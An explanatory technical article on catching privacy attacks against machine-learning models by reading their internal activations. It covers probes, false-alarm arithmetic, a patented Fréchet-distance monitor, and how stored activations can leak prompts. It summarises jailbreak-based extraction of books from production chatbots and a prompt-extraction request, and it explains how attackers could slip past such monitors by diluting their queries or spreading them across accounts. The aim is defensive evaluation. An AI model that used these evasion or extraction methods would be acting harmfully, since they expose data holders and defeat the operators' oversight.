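# Using a model's internal activations to detect privacy attacks against it

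## Privacy attacks, hidden states and how a detector is scored

A privacy attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to learn something the model's owner did not mean to disclose. The attacker may want to know whose records the model learned from, what those records contained, how the model works, or what confidential instructions it is running under. Most of these attacks require only the access any customer has, since the attacker just sends queries and studies the answers. While computing an answer, the model produces a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states, which stay on the operator's machines. Researchers have proposed reading these numbers to detect an attack as it happens.

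### Five attacks

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where confirming that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's error on the records it learns from, so in the simplest version of the attack, the attacker submits the record with its correct label and guesses "member" if the error is unusually low.

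Training-data extraction goes further and recovers the data itself. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and selected 1,800 samples to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability. More than 600 were verbatim training text, including one that contained a real person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Commercial systems are vulnerable too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) to recover 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro without a jailbreak.

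In a model inversion attack, the attacker works backwards from the model's answers to construct an input typical of one of its categories. Against a face-recognition system, this can produce a blurry portrait of a person the system recognises, but not an actual training photograph.

Model extraction, or model stealing, copies a model. The attacker usually queries a target model, collects its answers and trains a substitute on them, using each round to choose more informative queries for the next (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). When the copy is a language model trained on generated text, this is called distillation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 queries, each returning only a label, were enough to copy a small network for reading handwritten digits at 95% accuracy.

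Model stealing mainly harms the model's owner, who loses a trade secret. In a footnote, NIST describes the "privacy violation" as the loss of confidential information about the model. Oksuz and colleagues group model stealing with the other attacks partly because the literature does, and partly because a thief can practise membership inference or inversion on a stolen copy. The grouping is reasonable, but it can mislead. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, mathematically limits how well membership inference can work but provides no guarantee against model stealing. Similarly, a detector that looks for signs of memorisation may miss someone copying a digit reader, because the copying doesn't have to involve any memorised record.

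Context extraction targets secrets in the model's working text. For example, a shop's chatbot might have hidden instructions that include an unpublished discount code, and a customer might ask it to print everything above the first message. NIST calls the theft of such instructions prompt extraction. Documents that a system fetches while it works are also at risk. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*, describe assistants that draw on a user's past emails, where information that belongs in one setting can appear in another. These secrets were never in the training data, so extracting them doesn't depend on memorisation either.

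### Layers, activations and linear probes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, a legal essay on copyright, describe the computation plainly: a program copies the input into the first layer, uses the model's learned connection strengths to work out its effect on the second, and carries on to the last. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In the transformer design behind most current language models, a layer leaves that vector in place and adds an adjustment to it, computed from the vector and from those of earlier tokens:

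new vector = old vector + adjustment

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After layer 10, for example, it is typically a list of a few thousand numbers for each token.

An operator can also read the numbers inside a layer before the layer adds its output to the residual stream. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared numbers from different places in Pythia 1B, a small open model. Those that best separated memorised from unmemorised text came from inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. One reason Slonski suggests is that these numbers, unlike those in the residual stream, do not have to be carried forward into every later computation.

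A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation vector into a single score:

score = w·a + b

Here *a* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With a = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. To find *w* and *b*, a researcher collects activations from examples labelled, for instance, "attack" or "harmless", and fits the weights so that one group scores high and the other low. This does not change the model. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016, when researchers used it to test what information they could read from a frozen model's internals. Its use as a live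 safety monitor came later.

It is easy to fit a probe but harder to know what it has learned to detect. If every memorised example is a famous speech and every unmemorised one is random web text, the probe may learn to recognise speeches. Slonski therefore paired each memorised sample with an unmemorised one of similar style and length. A study of attack detection needs to match its harmless queries to the attacks in the same way.

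The approach depends on the operator being able to see more of the model than the attacker can. In the GPT-2 experiment, Carlini and colleagues allowed the attacker to compute the probability of any text, but not to inspect weights or hidden states. Customers of commercial systems may see less; Ahmed and colleagues worked from text alone, with no probabilities. The operator can inspect the weights and activations at every layer. This advantage mostly disappears with an openly released model, because anyone who downloads the weights can compute the same activations.

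Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read. They therefore contain no extra information about the user, and an ideal classifier given the same input could do at least as well without them. Activations can still save a detector a lot of computation, because the model has already processed the input. They seem most useful for questions about the model's own weights, such as whether it has memorised a particular paragraph, which nobody can tell from the paragraph alone.

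### Intent, contact and leak

An alarm can mean that the user is trying to obtain something they should not have (intent), that the query has activated memorised training data (contact), or that protected information has appeared in the answer (a leak). Cooper and Grimmelmann make related distinctions for copyright. They treat memorisation as a property of the model, regurgitation as the output of a near-exact copy whether or not anyone wanted it, and extraction as regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Contact falls between the stored data and the output, and only someone with access to the model's internals can observe it directly.

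A model can leak training data even when the user isn't trying to extract it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots ordinary writing tasks and found that on average 8–15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appear verbatim online. The longest copied passage came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Many of the shorter matches are stock phrases, but ordinary requests can also produce leaks that meet a stricter standard. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum for a valid extraction claim as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

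Examples of intent without a leak are just as easy to find. Ahmed and colleagues tried 5,179 variations of one prompt before GPT-4.1 continued the Harry Potter text, and the model refused to go on after the first chapter. An intent detector could have flagged any of the first 5,178 attempts, in which a leak detector would have had almost nothing to flag.

Slonski's experiments give an example of contact without a leak. Putting a full stop between every word of a memorised speech made the model much worse at predicting the next word, yet the memorisation probe still classified the speech as memorised. Slonski also found web text that the probe marked as memorised although the model predicted it poorly, with an average error equivalent to giving the correct token a probability below 14%. In a hand check of 1,000 such sequences, 79% were mostly memorised but had a few badly predicted tokens,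 often because they were templates with a changed name or detail. When Slonski retrained the probe to take prediction error into account, its average score on the poorly predicted text fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while its score on well-predicted memorised text fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. The same activations can therefore support a contact detector or something closer to a leak detector, depending on the labels used to train the probe.

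An output can also match a protected text without being a leak. In Cooper's example, a user types "Repeat after me" followed by the opening line of Harry Potter. The chatbot's reply matches the book, but the words came from the prompt. A filter that compares outputs with a list of protected texts would flag it. The model's internal activations might help tell repetition from memorisation. When Slonski placed five exact copies of a memorised speech ahead of it, the memorisation score at the last layer dropped from 98.6 to 40.8 out of 100, and the score from a separate repetition probe rose from 2.5 to 100. This result is at most a hint, because it comes from one small model and a set of speeches.

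The right target depends on what the operator plans to do. An operator needs evidence of intent to suspend an account, but evidence of a leak to withhold an answer. Results for one target may not carry over to the other. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting that a prompt injection is present from detecting that it worked.

### Using activations to attack, to audit and to defend

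Much of the research that links hidden states to privacy uses them for attacks or audits rather than to detect attackers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists activations among the signals that make membership inference stronger when the attacker can see them. In *LeakBoost*, Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) probe an image classifier's internal representations to bring out signs of membership, as a way for people with full access to the model to assess privacy risk. Auditors likewise run membership inference on their own model to see how much it leaks.

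In all of this work, the person reading the activations wants to know whether a record was in the training data, whereas a defender wants to know whether a user is trying to find that out. A patient who submits their own scan to a hospital's model may be innocently submitting a training record. Attackers also necessarily test many records that were never in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a formal game in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a training record or a fresh one. A detector that responded only to training records would miss about half of the queries in this game. Evidence that hidden states reveal membership is useful to a defender, but it concerns whether a query contains a training record, and researchers still have to show that it separates attackers from other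 users.

### True positives, false positives and AUC

A detector gives each query a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that do. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC (some papers write AUROC). It has a handy interpretation. Draw one attack and one harmless query at random; then

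AUC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

But AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues showed why this matters for membership inference. The simple low-error attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They contrast this with a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC would be about 0.51, which is usually read as nearly worthless, but it would completely expose the people it identified. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, and the advice applies equally to detectors.

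Gao found the same gap in activation monitors. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with visible information reached an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In a test on AI agents exposed to malicious instructions, a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action, again at the 5% setting. The sample was small, slightly below the minimum Gao had set in advance, but its size is unlikely to explain why the monitor missed every case.

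### Why rare attacks need very low false positive rates

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and, from the 999,900 harmless queries, 9,999 false ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. An analyst would have to check more than a hundred alarms, on average, to find one attack, and a system that blocked flagged queries automatically would mostly block harmless ones.

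For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in 100,000. Demonstrating such a rate takes a lot of data. Gao gives the minimum number *m* of independent harmless examples needed to certify a false positive rate α with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 harmless examples, with no false positives among them. For a rate of 9 in 100,000, it takes roughly 33,000. An evaluation with a few hundred harmless queries therefore cannot show that a detector meets the false positive rate a large service would need, however high its AUC.

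The operator may also need to reset the threshold after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates shifted the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUC barely changed. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, so the problem is fairly simple to fix if the operator notices it.

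Scoring whole accounts instead of single queries can improve or worsen the results, depending on the rule for flagging an account. Suppose the million queries come from 10,000 accounts with 100 queries each, and five of those accounts sent 20 attack queries each. Flagging every account with at least one alarm makes the results worse. At a 1% false-alarm rate per query, a harmless account has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one false alarm, so the operator flags about 6,300 harmless accounts to catch five attackers. Gao shows the same effect at a 5% rate, where the chance of at least one false alarm grows to 22.6% over 5 items, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20.

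The operator can instead wait for eight alarms before flagging an account. An attacking account produces about 18 from its attack queries alone, so the operator almost certainly catches all five attackers. A harmless account produces one alarm on average, and its chance of producing eight or more is under one in 100,000. The operator can therefore expect about 0.08 wrongful flags across all the harmless accounts. Almost every flag is now correct, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

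That result assumes that false alarms on harmless users are independent, and they probably aren't. A lawyer who quotes statutes, or a teacher who works with famous poems, may trigger a memorisation probe repeatedly. Suppose 50 harmless accounts like these have a false positive rate of 20%, while the rest have slightly less than 1%, so that the overall rate is still 1%. Nearly all 50 will pass the eight-alarm mark. The operator then has about 55 flagged accounts, five of which belong to attackers. One in eleven is still about ten times better than the query-by-query figure, but too low to justify suspending anyone without a closer look. An attacker can also evade detection by spreading the 100 queries over 100 accounts. This adds only about one alarm to each account, too few to stand out from the false alarms already there.

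## Comparing a stream of queries with reference activations

One query is often too little evidence for an alarm, because an honest user could have sent the same query. *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* (Jia, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that judges many queries together. It is US patent 12,328,331, which the security company HiddenLayer filed in February 2025 and obtained that June. The operator records the activations that a user's queries produce, then checks whether they follow roughly the same distribution as activations from legitimate queries. This method can in principle work from legitimate queries alone, unlike a probe, which has to be trained on labelled attacks.

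### From stored references to an alarm

Before opening the model to the public, the operator chooses one or more inner layers, runs the training data through the model and stores those layers' activations as the reference activations. Jia and colleagues treat the training data as a fair sample of legitimate use. That seems reasonable for a face-recognition system, which will keep receiving images of faces, but it is a worse fit for a language model, whose training text looks little like the questions people ask it. The inventors also allow reference activations from known benign queries, known malicious queries or both, which would probably work better for a chatbot.

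Once the model is in service, the monitor copies the activations from the same layers for every query. At intervals it computes two distances for each user. For the overall distance, it compares all the user's activations with all the references. For the class-conditioned distance, it first sorts the queries by the class the model assigned to them, such as "cat" or "dog", and compares each group with the references for that class. The patent gives no rule for combining the distances from several classes into one number, so an operator would have to choose one, such as the average or the maximum.

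The operator acts only if both distances exceed their thresholds, and can then block or alter the user's queries, withhold answers, block the user's IP address or alert an analyst. A low overall distance suggests varied, ordinary queries. A high overall distance with a low class-conditioned one suggests many similar but legitimate queries. The inventors give the example of video surveillance, where a fixed camera may send nearly the same picture all day.

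Jia and colleagues offer two ways to set the thresholds. The operator can collect only benign queries and put each threshold above the distances they produce, or construct both benign and attack queries and choose the thresholds that give the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Because real attacks are rare, an operator who tunes the thresholds on a balanced test will probably set them too low for real traffic. The detector in the earlier example, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, has an F1 of 0.94 when half the test cases are attacks but only about 0.02 when one in 10,000 is.

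### References without the training data

A security company that monitors someone else's model may never see the training data. Jia and colleagues propose generating artificial reference activations instead, using the fact that models tend to be most confident about data they trained on. The company ignores everything before the chosen layer and treats that layer's activations as numbers it can adjust freely. It starts with random noise or with activations from similar public data. If the model has a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales activations to mean 0 and variance 1, the company can choose the point just after that layer and start with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient ascent until the rest of the network gives a chosen class a very high probability. Repeating this for every class produces a full set of references.

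High confidence doesn't make an activation realistic, though. The adjustment techniques the inventors name, such as projected gradient descent, come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model confidently wrong. These techniques may well produce activations that no real photograph would. In model inversion, the attacker also searches for inputs that the model confidently places in a class, so references made by a similar search might resemble the attacker's later queries more than an honest user's. The honest user would then be farther from the references and look more suspicious than the attacker. Starting from public data and adjusting it only slightly should reduce this risk, but an operator with suitable public data might do just as well by using it unadjusted.

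### The Fréchet distance

Both metrics in the patent are Fréchet distances. For two sets of activations with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance is

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

A covariance matrix lists how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures how much the spread and shape differ.

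This formula does not appear in the patent, but Jia and colleagues almost certainly mean it. They describe the metric as a similarity "between curves" that takes account of the order of the points, which fits a separate Fréchet distance for curves. But a user's activations don't form a curve, and Jia and colleagues apply the metric to distributions throughout. They also cite *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Fréchet distance between network activations as a way to score image generators.

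*Poolformer* (2025) defines d² in general as the smallest possible average squared distance between partners when the points of one distribution are matched with those of the other. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, this definition reduces to the formula. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) explains that, in practice, researchers estimate a mean and covariance from each set of samples and treat both sets as Gaussian.

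The best published reason to expect the metric to detect altered inputs comes from image generation. Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles or swirling distortion to sets of images. They also mixed unrelated photographs into a set of celebrity faces. In every case the metric rose steadily as the disturbance increased. Those tests used a general image-recognition network and disturbed whole sets of images, so they don't show how well the metric would pick out an attacker among the users of a particular model.

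The formula uses only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) shows, as part of a proof, that the Gaussian version is never larger than the true distance between the distributions. It can be much smaller. Suppose the references follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker sends half the queries at exactly −1 and half at exactly +1. These queries also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives 0, although the true squared distance is about 0.40.

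Sample size is probably a bigger practical problem. A layer with 4,096 numbers per token has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a typical user might send 100 queries. If the 4,096 numbers were independent, each with variance 1, and the user's queries came from exactly the reference distribution, the true distance would be 0, but the estimate from 100 queries would be roughly 7,000. A shift of one standard deviation in all 4,096 numbers would add only 4,096 to the true distance. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which should shrink the error, but an operator would still have to compare each user with benign users who sent a similar number of queries, or first compress the activations to far fewer dimensions. The class-conditioned distance makes the shortage worse by dividing the same queries into smaller groups.

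### A worked example

With one number per query, the covariance is just the variance, and the formula reduces to

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the references as a whole have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those for the class "car park" have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15. The operator sets the thresholds at 0.5 overall and 0.05 within the class. The model labels every query from the last two users "car park". All of these numbers are illustrative.

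| User's queries | Mean | Standard deviation | Overall d² | Within-class d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, benign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | makes no difference | no alarm |
| Repetitive, benign | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.0025 | no alarm |
| Attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.1625 | alarm |

For the repetitive user, the overall distance is 0.5² + 0.9² = 0.25 + 0.81. Most of it comes from the narrow spread of the queries, so any user who sends the same kind of picture all day would have a similar score. The class-conditioned distance removes most of this contribution because the class references are narrow too. The attacker's queries are just as narrow, but they are also 0.4 away from the class average, which contributes 0.16 of the attacker's class-conditioned distance of 0.1625.

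Jia and colleagues also suggest a score modelled on the Inception score, an older measure for image generators. Their score is high when the model is confident about each query and the queries cover many classes. It would reintroduce the surveillance problem, because queries from a camera that only films a car park cover one class and get the lowest possible score.

### Where the two thresholds fail

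A class average covers all car parks, but each camera films only one, so a harmless camera's pictures can be far from the average. Suppose one camera's pictures have mean 0.8, two standard deviations from the class average, and standard deviation 0.1. The within-class distance is 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925, and the overall distance is 1.45. Both exceed their thresholds, so the operator gets a false alarm. Raising the within-class threshold to 0.1 would prevent this and still catch the attacker, but by a smaller margin.

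Requiring both distances to be high reduces false alarms, but an attacker then only has to lower one of them. The easiest way is to add ordinary queries. If the attacker in the table adds one varied, benign query for every attack query, the mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 0.75. The overall distance falls from 1.62 to 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the operator takes no action whatever the class-conditioned distance is. With four ordinary queries per attack query, the overall distance falls to about 0.09. The attacker only has to send the extra queries. The patent does not discuss attackers who know about the defence.

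The method is most promising against attacks that need many unnatural inputs. For example, when a model returns only a label, an attacker can infer whether a record was in the training data by repeatedly altering the record to see how much change it takes to flip the label. Hundreds of distorted copies of one record should produce activations that are tightly clustered and far from those of natural data, like those from the attack in the table. Some model inversion attacks also send long series of artificial inputs. The inventors cite label-only attacks of both kinds.

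Other attacks don't need unnatural queries. In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker submits the exact record once, and a single query gives no distribution to compare with the references. Even an attacker who tests a thousand real patients' scans may look just like a hospital that sends a thousand scans. If the operator built the references from the training data, any scans that were in that data match reference points exactly. Better thresholds would not help against this kind of attack, because the flaw lies in what the distance measures.

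### Naming the record under attack

Jia and colleagues have a separate rule for working out which training record an attacker is after. It requires the training data. For each record *i*, the operator finds the *k* other training records with the closest activations and computes the average distance to them, rᵢ. If a new query produces activation *a*, the monitor flags record *i* when

‖a − aᵢ‖ < rᵢ

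The operator can raise an alert once a record has collected more than a set number of flags.

A query that contains the exact record has a distance of zero, so this rule catches the single natural query that the distribution test misses. Unfortunately, it also flags records when honest users send anything similar. How often this happens is easy to work out if honest queries come from the same population as the training data. Take k = 1. A query then flags record *i* only if it is closer to *i* than every other training record is. With *n* training records, there are *n* candidates for the closest neighbour of *i*: the other n − 1 records and the query. By symmetry each is equally likely, so the query has a 1/n chance of flagging that record. Adding this up over all *n* records gives

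expected flags per honest query = n × 1/n = 1

So an honest query flags one record on average, and a larger *k* can only raise that number. If a model trained on 50,000 records answers a million honest queries, each record would get about 20 false flags, and one more from an attacker would not stand out. This calculation assumes that the model's activations are similar for training records and new records. They may differ if the model has memorised its training data, and honest queries might then produce fewer flags, but an operator would have to measure this before relying on the rule.

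The rule looks more useful as a follow-up to the distribution test. In one of the patent's claims, the operator identifies the targeted record only after that test has pointed to an attack. The monitor then has far fewer queries to examine, and a false flag does less harm because an analyst is already looking at the account. A hospital could use the results to work out which patients' privacy might be at risk. However, the rule is never applied to a lone query containing the exact record, because such a query doesn't trigger the distribution test.

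### Adapting the method to language models

Jia and colleagues identify two obstacles for language models: each layer has too many activations to compare efficiently, and prompts don't come with class labels.

Their answer to the first is a surrogate, a more compact stand-in for the protected model. They propose building it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way of training an existing model further. LoRA leaves the original weights W alone and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

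new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An input *x* passes through a bottleneck, A*x*, of only 16 numbers. The inventors would take an openly available base model, fine-tune it in this way on data similar to the protected model's, and compare activations in this surrogate, presumably those at the bottleneck. Using the bottleneck would also help with the sample-size problem, because the covariance matrix of 16 numbers has only 136 distinct entries.

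LoRA ordinarily doesn't make a model smaller, although the inventors write as if it did. The original weights still have to run, so the surrogate takes little compute only if it starts from a small base model. Either way, the operator has to process each query a second time, which gives up one of the method's main advantages, that the activations are already available. More importantly, the surrogate has different weights and, even if trained on similar data, may not have memorised the same records. Its activations could still help detect odd prompts, but they would be a poor guide to whether those prompts have activated anything the protected model memorised.

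The inventors use function calls to label prompts. A chatbot connected to other software often answers a request by calling a named function, such as get_weather for a question about the weather in London, and that name can serve as the prompt's class. For ambiguous prompts, the inventors suggest a weighted vote among several models or a human decision, and they would split a prompt that contains several tasks. This labeling could work well for a customer-service bot with a dozen functions. But a request to continue a passage from a book, a typical attempt at training-data extraction, might not call any function. It would then fall into a catch-all class with most ordinary conversation, and such a broad class would do little to separate attackers from honest users.

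A language model produces an activation vector for every token, but the Fréchet distance needs one vector per prompt. The inventors also don't explain in the specification whether to use the last token's vector, an average or something else.

### Claims of success without figures

According to Jia and colleagues, "empirical results" showed that the overall distance separates legitimate queries from adversarial ones and that the class-conditioned distance handles legitimate queries with high similarity. They also claim that their method needs less computation and has "significantly lower false positive rates" than conventional methods. They give no detection rate, false positive rate or AUC, and they don't name the models, datasets or attacks they tested. They cite PrivMon, an earlier system that monitors a stream of queries for privacy attacks, but report no comparison with it. The four inventors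 (Hengrui Jia, Ravikumar Balakrishnan, Zeliang Kan and Jason Martin) do not appear to have published a later paper with the missing results.

This is normal for a patent, since examiners ask whether an invention is new and not obvious, and applicants don't have to show how well it performs. The inventors may have good results, but outsiders can't check them. The weaknesses above are serious enough that the method needs a public test before anyone relies on it. FDINet, which detects model stealing and, like this method, compares inner-layer features with stored ones, has had such a test.

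### The privacy cost of keeping activations

A monitor that compares activations over time has to keep some record of them. The patent's basic design stores users' activations for periodic analysis, and in several versions the analysis runs in a separate environment that a security company could operate. At least for language models, such records are not necessarily safe, even though activations are just long lists of numbers.

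*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., USENIX Security 2025) considers almost exactly this situation. The attacker is an outside auditor who has permission to read a model's internal states for safety monitoring, and who secretly saves them to reconstruct users' prompts later. The auditor doesn't interact with the users or tamper with the model.

An auditor who has the model's weights can reconstruct the input from the saved activations. The auditor starts with a blank set of input vectors, runs them through the model and adjusts them until the resulting activations match the saved ones, then replaces each vector with the closest real token. This works well in early layers but becomes unstable in deeper ones, where the adjustments grow too large. For deep layers, Dong and colleagues instead build each input vector from a fixed set of basic directions and adjust only how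 much of each direction to use. For Meta's Llama-3, this means choosing about 4,000 such amounts per token instead of scores for more than 120,000 candidate tokens.

They tested both versions on 479 short prompts to the 32-layer Llama-2. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered perfectly. Token F1 measures the overlap between the recovered tokens and the real ones, with 100 as the maximum.

| Layer | Method | Exact match | Token F1 |
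|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | direct adjustment | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | basic directions | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | basic directions | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | basic directions | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | basic directions | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Perfect recovery is harder from deeper layers, but an attacker can still recover more than half of the text from the last layer, as measured by F1. Long prompts are vulnerable too. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama-3 with a token F1 of 86.9. Many of the errors were harmless to the attacker, such as "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend".

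An auditor without the model's weights can train a second model on their own prompts to translate activations into text. Dong and colleagues trained one on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts, and it reached a token F1 of 81.6 on inputs of around 1,000 tokens. It did badly on programming questions, which were unlike its training prompts.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for these results. It proves that in standard transformer language models, different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, except with special combinations of weights that ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. In a test of about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models, no two prompts had the same activations. An attacker who has the weights and one layer's activations for every token can recover the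 prompt with a simple search. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first saved vector, keeps it, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, this search recovered every token from GPT-2's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

An attacker can also tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran reconstructed prompts back through GPT-2 and compared the resulting activations with the saved ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed reconstructions than for correct ones.

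Storing only one vector per prompt would help somewhat. The vector identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a whole prompt from it efficiently. Storing one vector still offers little protection against guessing, because an attacker who suspects that a user sent a particular message can run that message through the model and check whether the vectors match.

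Adding noise is the obvious remedy, but the published results look discouraging at first. Dong and colleagues found that small amounts of noise left the prompts readable, while amounts large enough to hide them lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test to chance level. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on single activation vectors. None combined moderate usefulness with moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the noise settings and tried to match each vector to its prompt.

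Both papers, however, measure usefulness by how well the model works when it continues from the noisy activations. A monitor can add noise to its own copy of the activations without changing the model's answer. The Fréchet test may still work well with this noise. Independent noise with mean zero doesn't shift the expected average of a user's activations, and it adds a known amount to their covariance, which the operator can subtract. The monitor does need more queries to reach the same precision. Bell shows that strong noise can protect text: one attack recovered 94% of prompts from clean GPT-2 activations and none after a particular kind of noise was added. Neither paper tested a detector, so it is unknown whether one would still work at that level of noise.

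An operator can also avoid keeping individual vectors. The Fréchet distance needs only a mean and a covariance, so the monitor can update running totals after each query and discard the activations. Once a user has sent enough queries, the totals reveal little about any one prompt, but after the first query the mean is that query's activation. Each user's totals would take up more space than the activations of 2,000 queries if the monitor used a full 4,096-number layer, but very little space if it used 16 numbers per query.

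The nearest-neighbour rule can't use running totals because it needs a separate stored activation for every training record. For a language model, those activations may be enough to reconstruct the records. Image models have a similar problem. *NoPeek* (2020) notes that activations after a single layer usually still reveal a great deal about the picture, and tests its defence by trying to reconstruct people's faces from the activations. An operator who adopts the rule to protect the training data must therefore also secure the stored activations, since they may reveal the same data.

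## Detecting model-stealing queries from a classifier's inner layers

To copy an image classifier, a thief needs its answers to thousands of varied images. The thief rarely has the owner's training images, so has to find or make substitutes, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that these substitutes tend to produce activations unlike those of the training images, and built a detector, FDINet, that uses this difference.

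### Where a thief gets images

Yao and colleagues tested six attacks, two for each of three sources of images. Knockoff and ActiveThief use substitute natural images from a public collection, which may only partly match the model's subject. JBA and T-RND use adversarial examples, which the thief makes by slightly changing a few real training images to find where the model switches from one class to another. DFME and DaST use synthetic images, which a generator network produces from random noise. DFME trains its generator to produce images for which the copy and the original give different outputs, so the images need not look like photographs.

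Yao and colleagues argue that all three kinds of query produce unusual activations because an attacker sends a wide range of inputs to learn more from the answers. An ordinary customer sends a narrower range, such as only traffic signs to a traffic-sign classifier.

The best evidence that thieves explore more widely comes from image encoders, which return a long vector describing an image instead of a class label. In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) plotted one encoder's vectors for four public datasets, including house numbers and pictures of clothing, and each dataset filled its own small region. A customer with one task stays in one region, while a thief who wants to copy the whole encoder has to cover many. B4B divides the space of possible vectors into buckets and counts how many each user has reached.

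Queries that cover a lot of ground can still be close to the training data. The encoder was trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, and Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier findings that ImageNet is also a better source of stealing queries than a narrower dataset. A thief who uses it sends images that resemble the training data more than the honest customers' images do. FDINet measures distance from the training data, so it would probably score the honest customers as more suspicious than the thief. It is better suited to a model with one narrow task.

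### From anchor images to an alarm

The operator first picks K anchor images for each class. These are training images that the model classifies with high confidence, and Yao and colleagues take them to lie near the centre of the class. When a query *x* arrives, the model assigns it a class, and the detector compares it with that class's anchors at L layers. For anchor *j* and layer *l*, the feature distortion index is

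I(j, l) = ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(aⱼ)‖

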